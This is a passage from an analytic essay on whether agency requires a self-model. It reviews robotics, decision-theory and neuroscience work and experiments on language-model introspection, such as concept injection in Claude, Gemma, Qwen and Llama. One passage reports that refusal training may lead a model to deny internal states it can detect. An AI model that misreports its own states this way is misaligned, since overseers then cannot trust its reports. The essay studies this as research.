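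A body model can help a robot meet the options condition by letting it compare several ways of walking before trying one. Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, propose an "action field" that comes even closer to that condition. It is the set of actions that an agent could carry out in its current situation, represented by their possible effects. Their simulated agent also tracks how well its predictions come true and uses this "sense of control" to adjust how it acts. Neither system has to represent its own choice between the actions, and even an accurate body model can leave out the program that decides how to move.

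### A small network that alters its own input

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, tested how little a system needs to separate its own effects from the rest of the world. A neural network with fewer than 100,000 parameters received four wavy, slightly noisy signals and learned to predict their next values. A fixed formula turned the network's internal state into an action, which changed the first signal. In a control version, random noise with the same mean, variance and rate of change changed that signal instead.

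Ye then disconnected the action for 2,000 steps. The network that had been acting recovered to 74.8% of its baseline accuracy, compared with 57.2% for the control. Ye concludes that the first network had implicitly learned which changes it caused. However, these figures come from a single run, and the control's noise was probably harder to predict than the network's action, because the action depended on the same internal state that the network used for its predictions and the noise did not. This could explain some or all of the difference. A better control would alter the signal just as predictably, but independently of the network's output.

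In a second test, Ye trained both versions to keep a readable record of whether they were currently acting. A simple classifier could read this from the internal state with 95.3% accuracy in the acting network and 91.9% in the control. Ye then stopped this training and ran both for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was still 94.9% in the acting network but fell to 53.9%, close to chance, in the control. Ye's explanation is that a network keeps such a record only if the record helps it predict its inputs.

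The network was much worse at keeping a record of what it had just done. In the 50 steps after the network stopped acting, a classifier recognised only 12.3% of the moments as "recently acted", even though Ye had trained the network to record this. Adding one input, a running average of the size of the network's recent actions, raised the figure to 56.5%. Ye compares this input to proprioception, the sense of one's own body position and movement. The rise is not very surprising, since the new input contained almost exactly the information that the classifier was meant to detect.

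The new input did not improve prediction. Ye compared a predictor that received the current action with one that did not. Receiving the action reduced prediction error by 80.7% with the new input and by 81.1% without it. A system can therefore use its own action to predict well while keeping almost no readable record of having acted, so the lack of such a record does not show that the system ignores its own actions.

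Ye also tried training the network to choose actions that maximized this reduction. In five runs, the network settled on an almost constant action, and the reduction disappeared. An action that never varies looks like a fixed feature of the world, so a system has to vary its actions to learn what they do.

### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Ye's better predictor has a separate input for the action. A *sequence model*, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, including its own outputs. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a model can mistake its own outputs for information about the world.

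In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the correct box. In those records, the chosen box always contains the prize. The model then has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It predicts that the expert would open each box with probability 0.5, so it picks one at random. Suppose it picks box 1:

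```
Reading the choice as the expert's:
    P(prize in box 1 | box 1) = (0.5 × 1) / ((0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0)) = 1

Treating the choice as an intervention:
    P(prize in box 1 | do(box 1)) = 0.5
```

The first calculation makes the model assign probability 1 to winning, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The second calculation cuts the link between the prize's location and the choice, because the model had no information about the location when it chose. The model can still learn from seeing what is inside the box.

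The delusion can also survive feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, pulling each of the others 10% of the time. A model that treats its own pulls as the expert's will raise the probability it gives to an arm being best from 20% to 60% just by pulling it once at random. Even if the arm then pays nothing, the model ends up more confident in it than before the pull. Compared with any other arm, the pull multiplies the odds that this one is best by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and the failure only divides them by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so the odds double.

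Each method ran in three simulations of 20 pulls. Across the last five pulls of all three runs, the models that treated their pulls as interventions chose the best arm 14 times out of 15. The models that treated their pulls as evidence chose it 5 times out of 15. All five of those choices came from one run, and in the other two runs the models mostly repeated a bad arm. Three runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the arithmetic shows why it happens.

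Ortega and colleagues compare the remedy to an efference copy, since both stop a system from mistaking its own action for an outside event. In their training method, the model chooses an action, and the expert is then asked what they would have done at that point. The model's choice stays in the history, but the expert's answer provides the correction. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's own mistakes. Recordings are generally not enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after an action the expert never took.

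Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can have the same problem. They imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. The effect should be small when the conversation contains plenty of information about the facts, and it disappears if nothing hidden from the model influenced the people who wrote the training text. Current chat systems usually mark which turns the model produced, so the network can tell them apart, but the marking alone does not guarantee that it treats its own turns as interventions.

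### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI, the theoretical ideal agent, avoids the delusion because its world model assigns no probabilities to its own actions. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates these weights using only what it perceives. It then plans the actions with the highest expected reward. The model takes the action as an input, as McCarthy's Result(a, s) does, and does not include the planner that chooses it.

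Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, compare AIXI with two kinds of agent that do predict their own actions. Self-AIXI, which other researchers proposed in 2023, has one set of hypotheses about its environment and a separate set about its own policy. What it perceives changes only the first set, and what it does changes only the second. The *embedded* agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose have a single set of hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. The combined prediction ρ has two factors:

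```
ρ(a, e | history) = ρ(a | history) × ρ(e | history, a)
```

Here a is the agent's next action and e is what it perceives afterwards. The first factor is the self-model, which predicts a, and the second is the environment model, which predicts e.

The self-model affects planning in only some of these agents. A full planner looks indefinitely far ahead and assumes it will act optimally at every later step, so it does not need to forecast what it will actually do. A one-step planner compares only its immediate actions and uses the self-model to predict its behaviour after that. In Professor Procrastinate's position, a one-step planner that predicted a 30% chance of writing the review would decline, whereas a full planner would accept because it would plan to write the review.

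The full planner is right to accept if it will follow its plan. The one-step planner's forecast may be too pessimistic. If it accepted, it would compare writing with not writing, find writing better, and write the review. Its self-model could then learn to expect this. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, planners that look only a few steps ahead eventually do as well as full planners. But an agent that keeps declining never finds out that it would have written the review.

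A self-model can also affect cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy, Meulemans and colleagues give each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent thinks that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability p:

```
Cooperate:  (p × 2) + ((1 − p) × 0) = 2p
Defect:     (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 3) = 3 − 2p
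```

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if p is above 0.75. An embedded agent can come to believe that p is this high because its hypotheses can link its own policy to the other player's. Self-AIXI also has a self-model, but it would defect because it does not treat its own action as evidence about anyone else. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that an embedded agent whose beliefs about itself and its environment are independent behaves like an agent with two separate models. A self-model therefore leads to cooperation here only if it is linked to the agent's beliefs about its environment.

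Embedded agents treat their own actions as evidence, which Ortega and colleagues warn against. The two results are compatible, because the delusion in the two-box example comes from a false belief about who is choosing. The model learned only about an informed expert, so it treated its own random pick as the expert's. An embedded agent could instead consider two universes, one with the prize in box 1 and one with it in box 2, in both of which it picks at random. Learning that it picked box 1 would then leave the probability that the prize is there at 50%, without an intervention. An accurate self-model can therefore prevent the delusion, but an intervention prevents it even when the self-model is wrong or missing.

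Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent's predictions eventually become accurate if it gives some initial weight to the true universe, which includes the agent. This requirement is difficult to meet because that universe also contains the agent's predictions. They solve the problem with reflective oracles and a similar device of their own. The resulting agents are mathematical ideals that no ordinary program could implement exactly.

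Even for these agents, the guarantee covers only the actions they actually take. Meulemans and colleagues note that a planning agent might believe that any departure from its current policy would be disastrous. If it never departs, nothing will correct the belief. The five-and-ten agent has the same problem with the $10 bill.

### What a capable agent's world model leaves out

AIXI has a world model by design, but recent theorems suggest that any sufficiently capable agent must have one. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals with many steps, its choices contain an accurate model of how its environment responds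 to its actions. The model becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often and the goals get longer, but an agent that pursues only immediate goals does not need one.

The proof gives a way to extract the model. Suppose the mouse on the ice could pursue any goal an experimenter set. For different values of k, the experimenter offers it a choice of two goals over 100 attempted moves to the right, "slip at most k times" and "slip more than k times". If the slip chance is 0.25, an ideal mouse will prefer the second goal when k is 24 or less and the first when k is 25 or more. The experimenter can divide the value of k at which the mouse switches by 100 to get the slip chance, without looking inside the mouse.

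This is a strong result about world models, but it does not show that the agent represents its own decision process. The experimenter recovers the chance of each outcome given an action, and the theorem does not cover how the agent represents the choice of that action. An agent made of an accurate table of outcomes and a planning program could satisfy the theorem without any description of the planning program. The searching tic-tac-toe program has this structure on a small scale.

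The 2025 theorem also assumes that the environment follows fixed rules under which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Newcomb's predictor breaks this assumption if it responds to the participant's decision rule, so the theorem does not cover the situations in which an agent has most reason to represent its own rule. Because the method uses only the agent's choices, an enormous table listing the right move for every goal would also pass. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains information about the world, but it does not show that the agent consults a model when it decides.

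Recognising one's effects, predicting one's actions and representing one's decision are therefore three different abilities. The fly can distinguish its own movement from the cylinder's without predicting what it will do next. A program trained on a log of its own past moves could predict its next move accurately and still be unable to tell which changes on the screen it had caused. Neither ability requires a system to represent its decision as settling which option it takes.

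The ideal embedded agents come closest to the third achievement, because their hypotheses can include universes in which a planner like their own compares actions and picks one. But a hypothesis in which a table lists the same actions would make the same predictions, so an agent could never learn from experience which of the two describes it. Because it prefers simpler hypotheses, it would favour the planner whenever the planner has the shorter description, which would usually be the case in a complicated world. An agent with less reason to prefer simple explanations could predict all its own actions correctly without representing any of them as a choice.

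## Whether the self-model affects the decision or only reports it

A program can represent its actions as choices without that representation affecting which action it takes. The game program, for example, logs its choice after its code has returned 0. The sensitivity condition excludes such programs.

Suppose a system's decision is f(M, W, P), where M is its self-model, W its world model and P its preferences. The decision is sensitive to the self-model if f(M′, W, P) differs from f(M, W, P) for some other self-model M′. The change must also come from the comparison of options, not from a side effect such as a time-out.

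Sensitivity to a self-model differs from sensitivity to rewards or the environment. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests identifying a system's goal by the changes it adapts to. For example, a language model that adjusts its answers to each user's politics may have the goal of pleasing the user or of getting more reward. A researcher could test which goal it has by varying the users or the rewards, but a system with no self-model can adapt to both. To test for sensitivity to a self-model, the researcher has to change only what the system represents about itself, keeping the users, the rewards and the system's beliefs about them fixed.

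### A program that estimates its own accuracy

Suppose a game program can follow a safe line of play worth 0.7 or a hard line. The hard line is worth 1 if the program then plays correctly and 0 if it makes a mistake. A program without a self-model assumes that it will find the best move on every later turn, so it values the hard line at 1 and takes it. A programmer could instead store an estimate, q, of how often the program plays such lines correctly:

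```
Safe line:  0.7
Hard line:  (q × 1) + ((1 − q) × 0) = q
```

The program takes the safe line if q is 0.6 and the hard one if q is 0.8. An experimenter can therefore change the move by raising the stored number from 0.6 to 0.8, without changing the board, the value of each outcome or the program's actual skill. People use similar knowledge about themselves. *The attention schema theory* gives the example of dieters who know how attention affects their behaviour, and so avoid standing next to the dessert tray at a party.

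A second program takes the hard line because of a fixed rule, then writes, "I play these lines correctly 80% of the time, so I took the hard one." The first program could print the same sentence after the same move. If the experimenter changes the 80% to 60%, the second program will print a different explanation but still take the hard line. Its explanation lacks *grounding*, meaning that the process it describes did not cause the explanation.

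An edit that leaves the move unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes it. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.65 has no effect because both values are below the 0.7 threshold, so the experimenter should try values on both sides of it. The second program's explanation only reports the decision it describes, but it could affect a later game if the program read its log before playing again.

The number q describes how well the program will play later, but the self-model thesis also requires the program to represent its present decision as determining which line it takes. Suppose another entry records who will pick the line. If the entry lists the program, it compares the two lines and plays the better one. If the entry lists a human operator, the program prepares for both lines and waits. Changing the entry tests whether the program's behavior depends on how it represents its own decision. The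 entry is more than an ordinary switch only if the rest of the program uses it as information about who decides, as it does here when it prepares for both lines.

The self-model does not have to be true to pass these tests. The table shows what happens when the estimate and the program's real accuracy differ:

| Real accuracy | Estimate | Line taken | Average result | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
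| 60% | 60% | Safe | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 80% | Hard | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 60% | Safe | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 80% | Hard | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The program loses 0.1 per game from two of the errors and nothing from the error in the last row. The estimate determines the line in every row, so its accuracy affects how good the decisions are but not whether the self-model influences them.

### Disrupting a self-model in a trained network

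Wilterson and Graziano (2021) ran a test of this kind in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*. They trained a small neural network to catch a ball falling down a grid of 10 × 10 pixels. Random noise obscured the grid except inside a 3 × 3 window of attention, which the agent had to keep on the ball. A second grid showed the agent where its window was and served as its *attention schema*, a model of its own attention. The agent learned the task with the schema, and its performance fell sharply when they disabled the schema after training.

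That schema was an exact copy of the window's position, built in by the designers. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, gave their agent a second grid with a square that it could move independently of the window. They rewarded it only for tracking and catching the ball, and then disrupted the square in different ways:

| Second grid | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Catching reward (maximum 2) |
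|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| No square | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Separate agent with an exact copy built in | 3.73 | 1.77 |

Moving the square at random is a fairer test than removing it, because the agent had never trained with an empty second grid. It also leaves the ball, the paddle and the rewards unchanged. The large drop shows that the agent had learned to rely on the square.

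The square was an inaccurate copy of the window. Another network could predict the window's position from the square 61% of the time, compared with 40% when the square moved at random and 1.6% by chance. Yet the agent did about as well as one with an exact copy, and Piefke and colleagues conclude that "hints can suffice". The square helped most when the noise was moderate. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window was easy to see, so the agent had less use for a model of it.

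Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level. The agent had no other memory, so the square may have helped partly by storing information about earlier moments. More importantly for the self-model thesis, the square represented where the agent's attention was, not its options or its decision. The experiment is good evidence that a learned, inexact self-model can strongly affect what a system does, but it doesn't test the self-model that the thesis requires.

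### The Active Self

Human self-models seem to contain bigger errors than a wrong percentage. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI safety, argues that people picture their decisions as coming from an "Active Self" whose actions are not determined by prior causes. He traces this to how the brain learns to predict things. A rock soon stops being surprising, but a live mouse keeps doing things that people notice and can't predict in detail, so they come to think of unpredictability as a property of the mouse itself. They also notice plans in their own minds that they did not foresee, and similarly attribute them to an inner source.

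Byrnes thinks this source isn't real, and he attributes the unpredictability to people's limited knowledge of their own brains. But he thinks people's thoughts about themselves still influence their behaviour. Someone who dislikes cold water may like the idea of being a person who takes ice-cold showers, which makes them more likely to step in, though it may not be enough. Testing this would require changing how people feel about the thought of themselves in the shower without changing how they feel about cold water.

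In *Précis* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger denies that selves exist. In his view, some organisms have self-models, and what people call the self is the content of a self-model that its user cannot recognise as a model. He calls this *transparency*. It arises because people cannot attend to the earlier stages of processing that produced the model, so they take its content to be themselves. *Reading Thomas Metzinger*, a set of notes on the theory, contrasts this with imagination and lucid dreams, which people experience as representations.

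Metzinger's theory is about conscious experience, which functional agency does not require, but a program can have a similar limitation. A program that stores its accuracy as "0.6" cannot detect that the number is only an estimate. One that stores "6 correct out of 10" can account for the small sample of ten games and collect more data. The first program will have more trouble correcting a mistake about itself, but its estimate still affects its move.

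In *The Problem of Mental Action*, Metzinger considers the experience of taking control of one's own thoughts, as when people notice that their minds have wandered and return to what they were doing. At such moments they represent themselves as controlling what they think about or attend to. Metzinger says this representation might make the control possible, or it might have no function. It might also appear only at the end of a process that began without it, and perhaps then help people stop a train of thought. He says existing data do not settle which is true. He proposes blocking people's access to the representation to see whether their minds start to wander, which would be a test of sensitivity.

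He also argues that starting an action involves a useful kind of self-deception. In the theory he uses, the brain starts an arm movement by predicting the sensations of a moving arm while the arm is still at rest. It gives less weight to the evidence that the arm is not moving, and the arm then moves, which makes the prediction true. If this is correct, a false representation of one's own body helps to cause ordinary actions.

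### Explaining choices after the fact

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people feel they have willed an action when a fitting thought comes just before it and they notice no other cause, whether or not the thought caused the action. Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, interprets Wegner as claiming that separate brain systems produce the action and the experience of willing it. Nahmias calls this view "modular epiphenomenalism" and finds the evidence for it inconclusive.

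Some of that evidence comes from people with alien hand syndrome, in which a hand makes complex movements that its owner does not experience as willed. One patient's left hand made a checkers move he didn't want, and repeated it after he had corrected it with his right. Such cases show that purposeful-looking action can occur without the feeling of will, but they don't show that an ordinary player's thoughts have no effect. Even if the feeling never has any effect, the player's representation of the available moves could still influence the choice, and the self-model thesis depends only on that representation.

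Experiments on *choice blindness* provide better evidence that people can invent reasons. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then showed participants the face they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice, but on some trials they secretly showed them the other face instead. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. These reasons did not differ significantly from the reasons for real choices in features such as certainty, specificity and emotion.

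The effect has limits. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate 20 faces on ten-point scales, then had them justify three of their ratings, each changed by three points. The participants missed the change on nearly 41% of trials. But when they were told that some ratings had been false and tried to recall their original ones, they gave the false rating on only 3% of trials. Most of them had not replaced their memory of the original rating with the false one.

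On the swapped trials, participants resembled the program that writes its explanation after the move. Their explanations of real choices might come from the same process, since the wording was so similar to that on the swapped trials. But the experimenters swapped the faces after participants had chosen, so the results cannot show whether any self-model influenced the choice.

A false belief about having chosen may affect what people prefer later. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which participants thought they were choosing between options that flashed by too quickly to see. The options were dummies, so the choices were arbitrary. Participants later rated the "chosen" options more highly if they believed they had made the choice themselves, but not if they believed a computer had made it. This comes closer to a test of sensitivity, because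 a belief about who decided affected later preferences.

Many other studies of how choices affect preferences have a statistical problem. Picking one of two similarly rated items can reveal that a person already liked it slightly more, so later ratings may move apart even if the choice had no effect. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that blind choices avoid this problem because they do not reveal preferences, though it finds other weaknesses in a study that used similar methods with children and monkeys.

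Other researchers have tried to change a much more general belief about oneself. *Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games* describes studies in which participants read a passage by Francis Crick arguing against free will. In some of the studies, people who read it behaved more antisocially. In another, published in 2013, they slowed down less after making mistakes, a sign of weaker self-control. Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated that study online with a larger sample in *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* (2020) and did not find the effect. Even a reliable effect would be only indirect evidence about the self-model thesis, because someone who doubts free will in general can still represent the two routes home and choose between them.

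Researchers also disagree about how to measure the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects. Many experiments use *temporal binding*, such as the shift in the judged time of key presses. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, notes that binding may also reflect causality, predictability and attention, and that several studies have found no correlation between such measures and people's own judgements of control. According to Kong, researchers have concentrated on the control of movements and their effects, and have rarely measured the experience of making a decision. Evidence of this sort, including the work on the comparator model, therefore gives little indication of whether representing a decision helps produce it.

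### The argument from illusion

Byrnes's and Metzinger's accounts suggest an objection to the self-model thesis:

1. People's self-models represent their decisions as settling what they do, and represent nothing as determining those decisions.
2. In fact, processes in the brain determine the decisions.
3. People's self-models are therefore false about how they decide.
4. Representing something does not make it true. A program that represents itself as winning may still be losing.
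5. So a self-model that hides its mechanism cannot make a system an agent.

The Active Self combines the claim that nothing determines my decision with the claim that what I do depends on my decision. If the brain determines my decision, the first claim is false, but the second can still be true. The game program's move depends on whether q is above 0.7. The program would have moved differently if the comparison had come out the other way, even though its code and memory determine the result. A self-model can include this dependence and leave out the code, just as a road map shows which roads connect but not what they are made of.

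Byrnes argues that even if the laws of physics determine what someone will do, they do so through that person's thinking and deciding. Drescher makes the same point about choice machines.

A critic can accept all this and reply that the dependence matters, not the representation of it. A thermostat's output also depends on a comparison between the room's temperature and the set point. The defender therefore has to explain what representing the dependence adds. One answer is that it lets a system take facts about itself into account. A game program with a real accuracy of 60% averages 0.7 if its self-model includes that figure and 0.6 if its self-model predicts perfect play. The two programs differ in what they can do, but this doesn't settle whether only one of them should be called an agent.

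The critic could also argue that people need the false part of their self-model to deliberate. Byrnes describes people whose idea of an Active Self has disappeared, a change they call "awakening". If they still weigh their options and act on the result, the false part is unnecessary. Their own descriptions are weak evidence for the same reason as the explanations people give in choice-blindness experiments. Researchers would therefore need to study how such people decide.

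### Which errors matter

An error matters to the thesis if it breaks the connection between the self-model and the decision, or between the decision and the action. For the game program, the main cases are:

| Error in the self-model | Effect | Does the program still qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate of its accuracy is too high | It sometimes takes the hard line when it should not | Yes |
| It omits the program's code | Usually none, unless others can read the code | Yes |
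| It represents the decision as having no cause | None on the comparison of the two lines | Yes |
| It includes a third line that the rules forbid | The program may attempt an illegal move | Yes, if it can still compare the two legal lines |
| It represents the comparison as settling the move, but a separate circuit does | The comparison has no effect on the move | No, for that move |
| It describes a comparison that never took place | None on a move the program has already made | No |

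The errors in the last two rows would disqualify a particular system, or a particular move, without refuting the thesis. Evidence against the thesis would have to come from clear cases of agency, and people are the clearest. If experiments showed that people's representations of their options and decisions never influence what they do, the thesis would imply that people are not agents, and rejecting the thesis would be more reasonable than accepting that conclusion. The research on confabulation does not come close to showing this.

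Skilful action without self-reflection is a more serious difficulty. Byrnes imagines a smoker who is trying to quit but knows there is a cigarette at the bottom of a bag. The smoker takes everything out, gets the cigarette and puts everything back, without thinking of themselves as doing so. They have carried out a plan with several steps but may never have represented their own decision. Most people would say that the smoker got the cigarette on purpose. A defender of the thesis must either deny that the smoker exercised agency or accept that a decision can be represented without any thought about oneself. The second option would make it much easier for a simple program to meet the decision condition.

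## What experiments show about self-models in language models

Language models fluently describe their own decisions when asked, but these descriptions alone don't show that a model meets the options and decision conditions of the self-model thesis. A model might write that it considered two routes and picked the shorter one, and the game program that follows a fixed rule and then prints a reason for its move produces much the same kind of description.

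Language models can sound especially convincing because they learn to write by predicting a vast amount of text, including many people's accounts of how they made up their minds and a growing amount of writing by and about AI. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that a model can match a question to introspective passages from its training and answer without using any information about its own state. The answer may still be true. For example, a model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, is usually right, but it may write this only because its developers trained it to.

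### Four criteria and concept injection

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed a stricter standard. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model's description of its internal state counts as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
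- Internality: this influence runs inside the network. A model that notices something odd in its own earlier output and draws a conclusion from it does not qualify.
- Metacognitive representation: the network represents a fact about its own state, such as "this is a thought about love", and does not merely turn the state into words.

Suppose a researcher stimulates the part of a network that makes it write "love", then asks the model what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" because answers to that question usually begin that way, and finish with "love" because the stimulation makes that the most likely next word. This answer would meet the first three criteria but not the last, because nothing in the network represented a thought about love until the word appeared.

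Lindsey tested Claude models with a method called *concept injection*:

1. The researcher asks a model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records its *activations*, the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes text.
2. The researcher subtracts the average activations for other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents what is specific to bread.
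3. A new prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on some trials. It asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.
4. On the injection trials, the researcher adds the vector to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and answers it.
5. A second language model checks that the answer is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept.

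Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025 and one of the two best in the study, passed all these checks on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions it would normally answer "no", so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result.

The ability is real but unreliable. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed something about its own state. The evidence for metacognitive representation is also indirect. Lindsey argues that answering "yes, there is an injected thought" requires a step beyond just saying the concept.

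In another experiment, more relevant to agency, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had given it as an answer, although it made no sense there. The model disowned the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations from just before the answer, the model accepted the word as intended. This resembles Wegner's account of how people come to feel that they willed an action. The model's judgement about whether an output was its own depended on its earlier internal state, but the model made this judgement after the output, and the injection made the judgement wrong.

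### What the models detect

Other researchers have reproduced the basic result in models whose weights anyone can download. *Latent Introspection* (2026), for example, reports a replication in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and finds that the signal of an injection weakens in the network's final layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of the mechanism in Google's Gemma 3, where some features respond to an injection and suppress others that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

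The ability to detect injections comes from training done after the model has learned to predict text. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. Afterward, at one injection strength, it detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. When the researchers removed the internal direction responsible for refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, with a false alarm rate of 7.3%. Training a model to refuse may therefore also teach it to deny states it can detect.

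Detecting an injected concept is easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) presents evidence that two large open models notice something unusual and then largely guess what it was. Their most common wrong guess was "apple". When they named the right concept, it was because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it anyway.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they left the model's activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with some concept. Lindsey's result had replicated in both Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but both models often reported an injection on these trials too. Even when given a separate option to report manipulation through the prompt, the models could not reliably distinguish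 it from an injection.

This is a good reason to doubt that the models recognise interventions on their activations. It is a weaker objection to grounding, because the visible text was the same on injection and control trials, so the difference in the answers must have come from inside the network. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also kept the visible text fixed and found evidence that the reports depended on where the injection took place.

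Singh and colleagues raise a deeper objection about metacognitive representation. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and grounded, but the rule would represent its own state no more than a thermostat does. Singh and colleagues compare the missing ability to that of a *reflective* program, which can obtain descriptions of the values in its own memory and act on those descriptions. The decision condition requires something similar, and high accuracy alone can't show that a network has it.

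A state can influence a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected what they call a pain state, a pattern of activations that changed the model's behaviour. The model could learn to name this state without error. Without such training, all but one of the ways of asking produced no more reports of the state than matched controls did, and the exception produced an excess of 2.2 percentage points. These results concern the state's function and leave open whether the model felt anything.

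### A report and a decision with a shared cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied reports about decisions rather than injected thoughts. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had randomly generated weights from −100 to 100 for five attributes. The models saw only which option was correct, not the weights.

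Suppose Gregor's weights are −100 for noise and −40 for price, and two machines are otherwise identical. One is the quietest and most expensive available, and the other is the loudest and cheapest. On a scale from 0 to 1 for each attribute:

```
Quiet machine:  (−100 × 0) + (−40 × 1) = −40
Loud machine:   (−100 × 1) + (−40 × 0) = −100
```

Given enough examples such as "Gregor prefers the quiet machine", a model can choose correctly between machines it has not seen. The researchers used the model's choices to infer how heavily it weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report these weights. *Faithfulness* is the correlation between the inferred and reported weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

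Researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. All sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. In a longer study of that model, an early saved copy had a correlation of 0.82 between its choices and the intended weights, but the faithfulness of its self-reports was only 0.25. In a later copy, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Faithfulness rose even though the researchers never trained the model to report on itself.

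They suggest that the later copy stored the preferences in earlier layers, where the network's existing machinery for describing things could use them. When they removed groups of layers from the part they had trained, the later copy's choices and reports responded to removals 5 to 6 layers earlier, which supports this explanation. A 14-billion-parameter model's reports also improved when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

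Accurate reports could still be ungrounded, so Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause of the choice and the report. They trained small add-ons to the early and late copies, each for one new character, and kept 32 pairs in which both add-ons produced good choices but only the late copy's add-on produced faithful reports. They used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. They gradually increased each add-on's strength from zero to full and divided the resulting change among the add-on's parts, separately for the choice and the report.

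The similarity between the two sets of scores is 1 if the same parts matter equally for both tasks and about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. The report relied most on layer 38 in both groups, while the choice relied most on layer 38 in the faithful models and layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

These scores are only estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They kept the parts of an add-on that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the reduced add-on on the other task. An unfaithful add-on needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as a faithful one to recover the same share of its effect.

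This is the best evidence so far that a language model's report about a choice can have the same cause as the choice. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the test cannot reliably classify a single model. A model with accurate reports but a low score might be guessing correctly by some other means. Every faithful add-on was built on one saved copy and every unfaithful one on another, so other differences between those copies may have contributed to the difference in scores.

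For the self-model thesis, the more important limit is what the shared cause represents. The network may store the fact that Gregor dislikes noise, then use it both to choose for Gregor and to answer questions about the choice:

```
Stored preferences → Choice
Stored preferences → Report
```

Such a report is grounded, but it does not affect the choice. The stored preferences do affect the choice, but they are facts about a character, and a network could use them without representing that its own decision determines which machine is bought.

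### Privileged access

We might expect a system with a self-model to know things about itself that an equally well-informed outsider does not, which researchers call *privileged access*. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues introduced a test for this that many others have since used. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains, researchers train two models on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, it may be using information that only it has.

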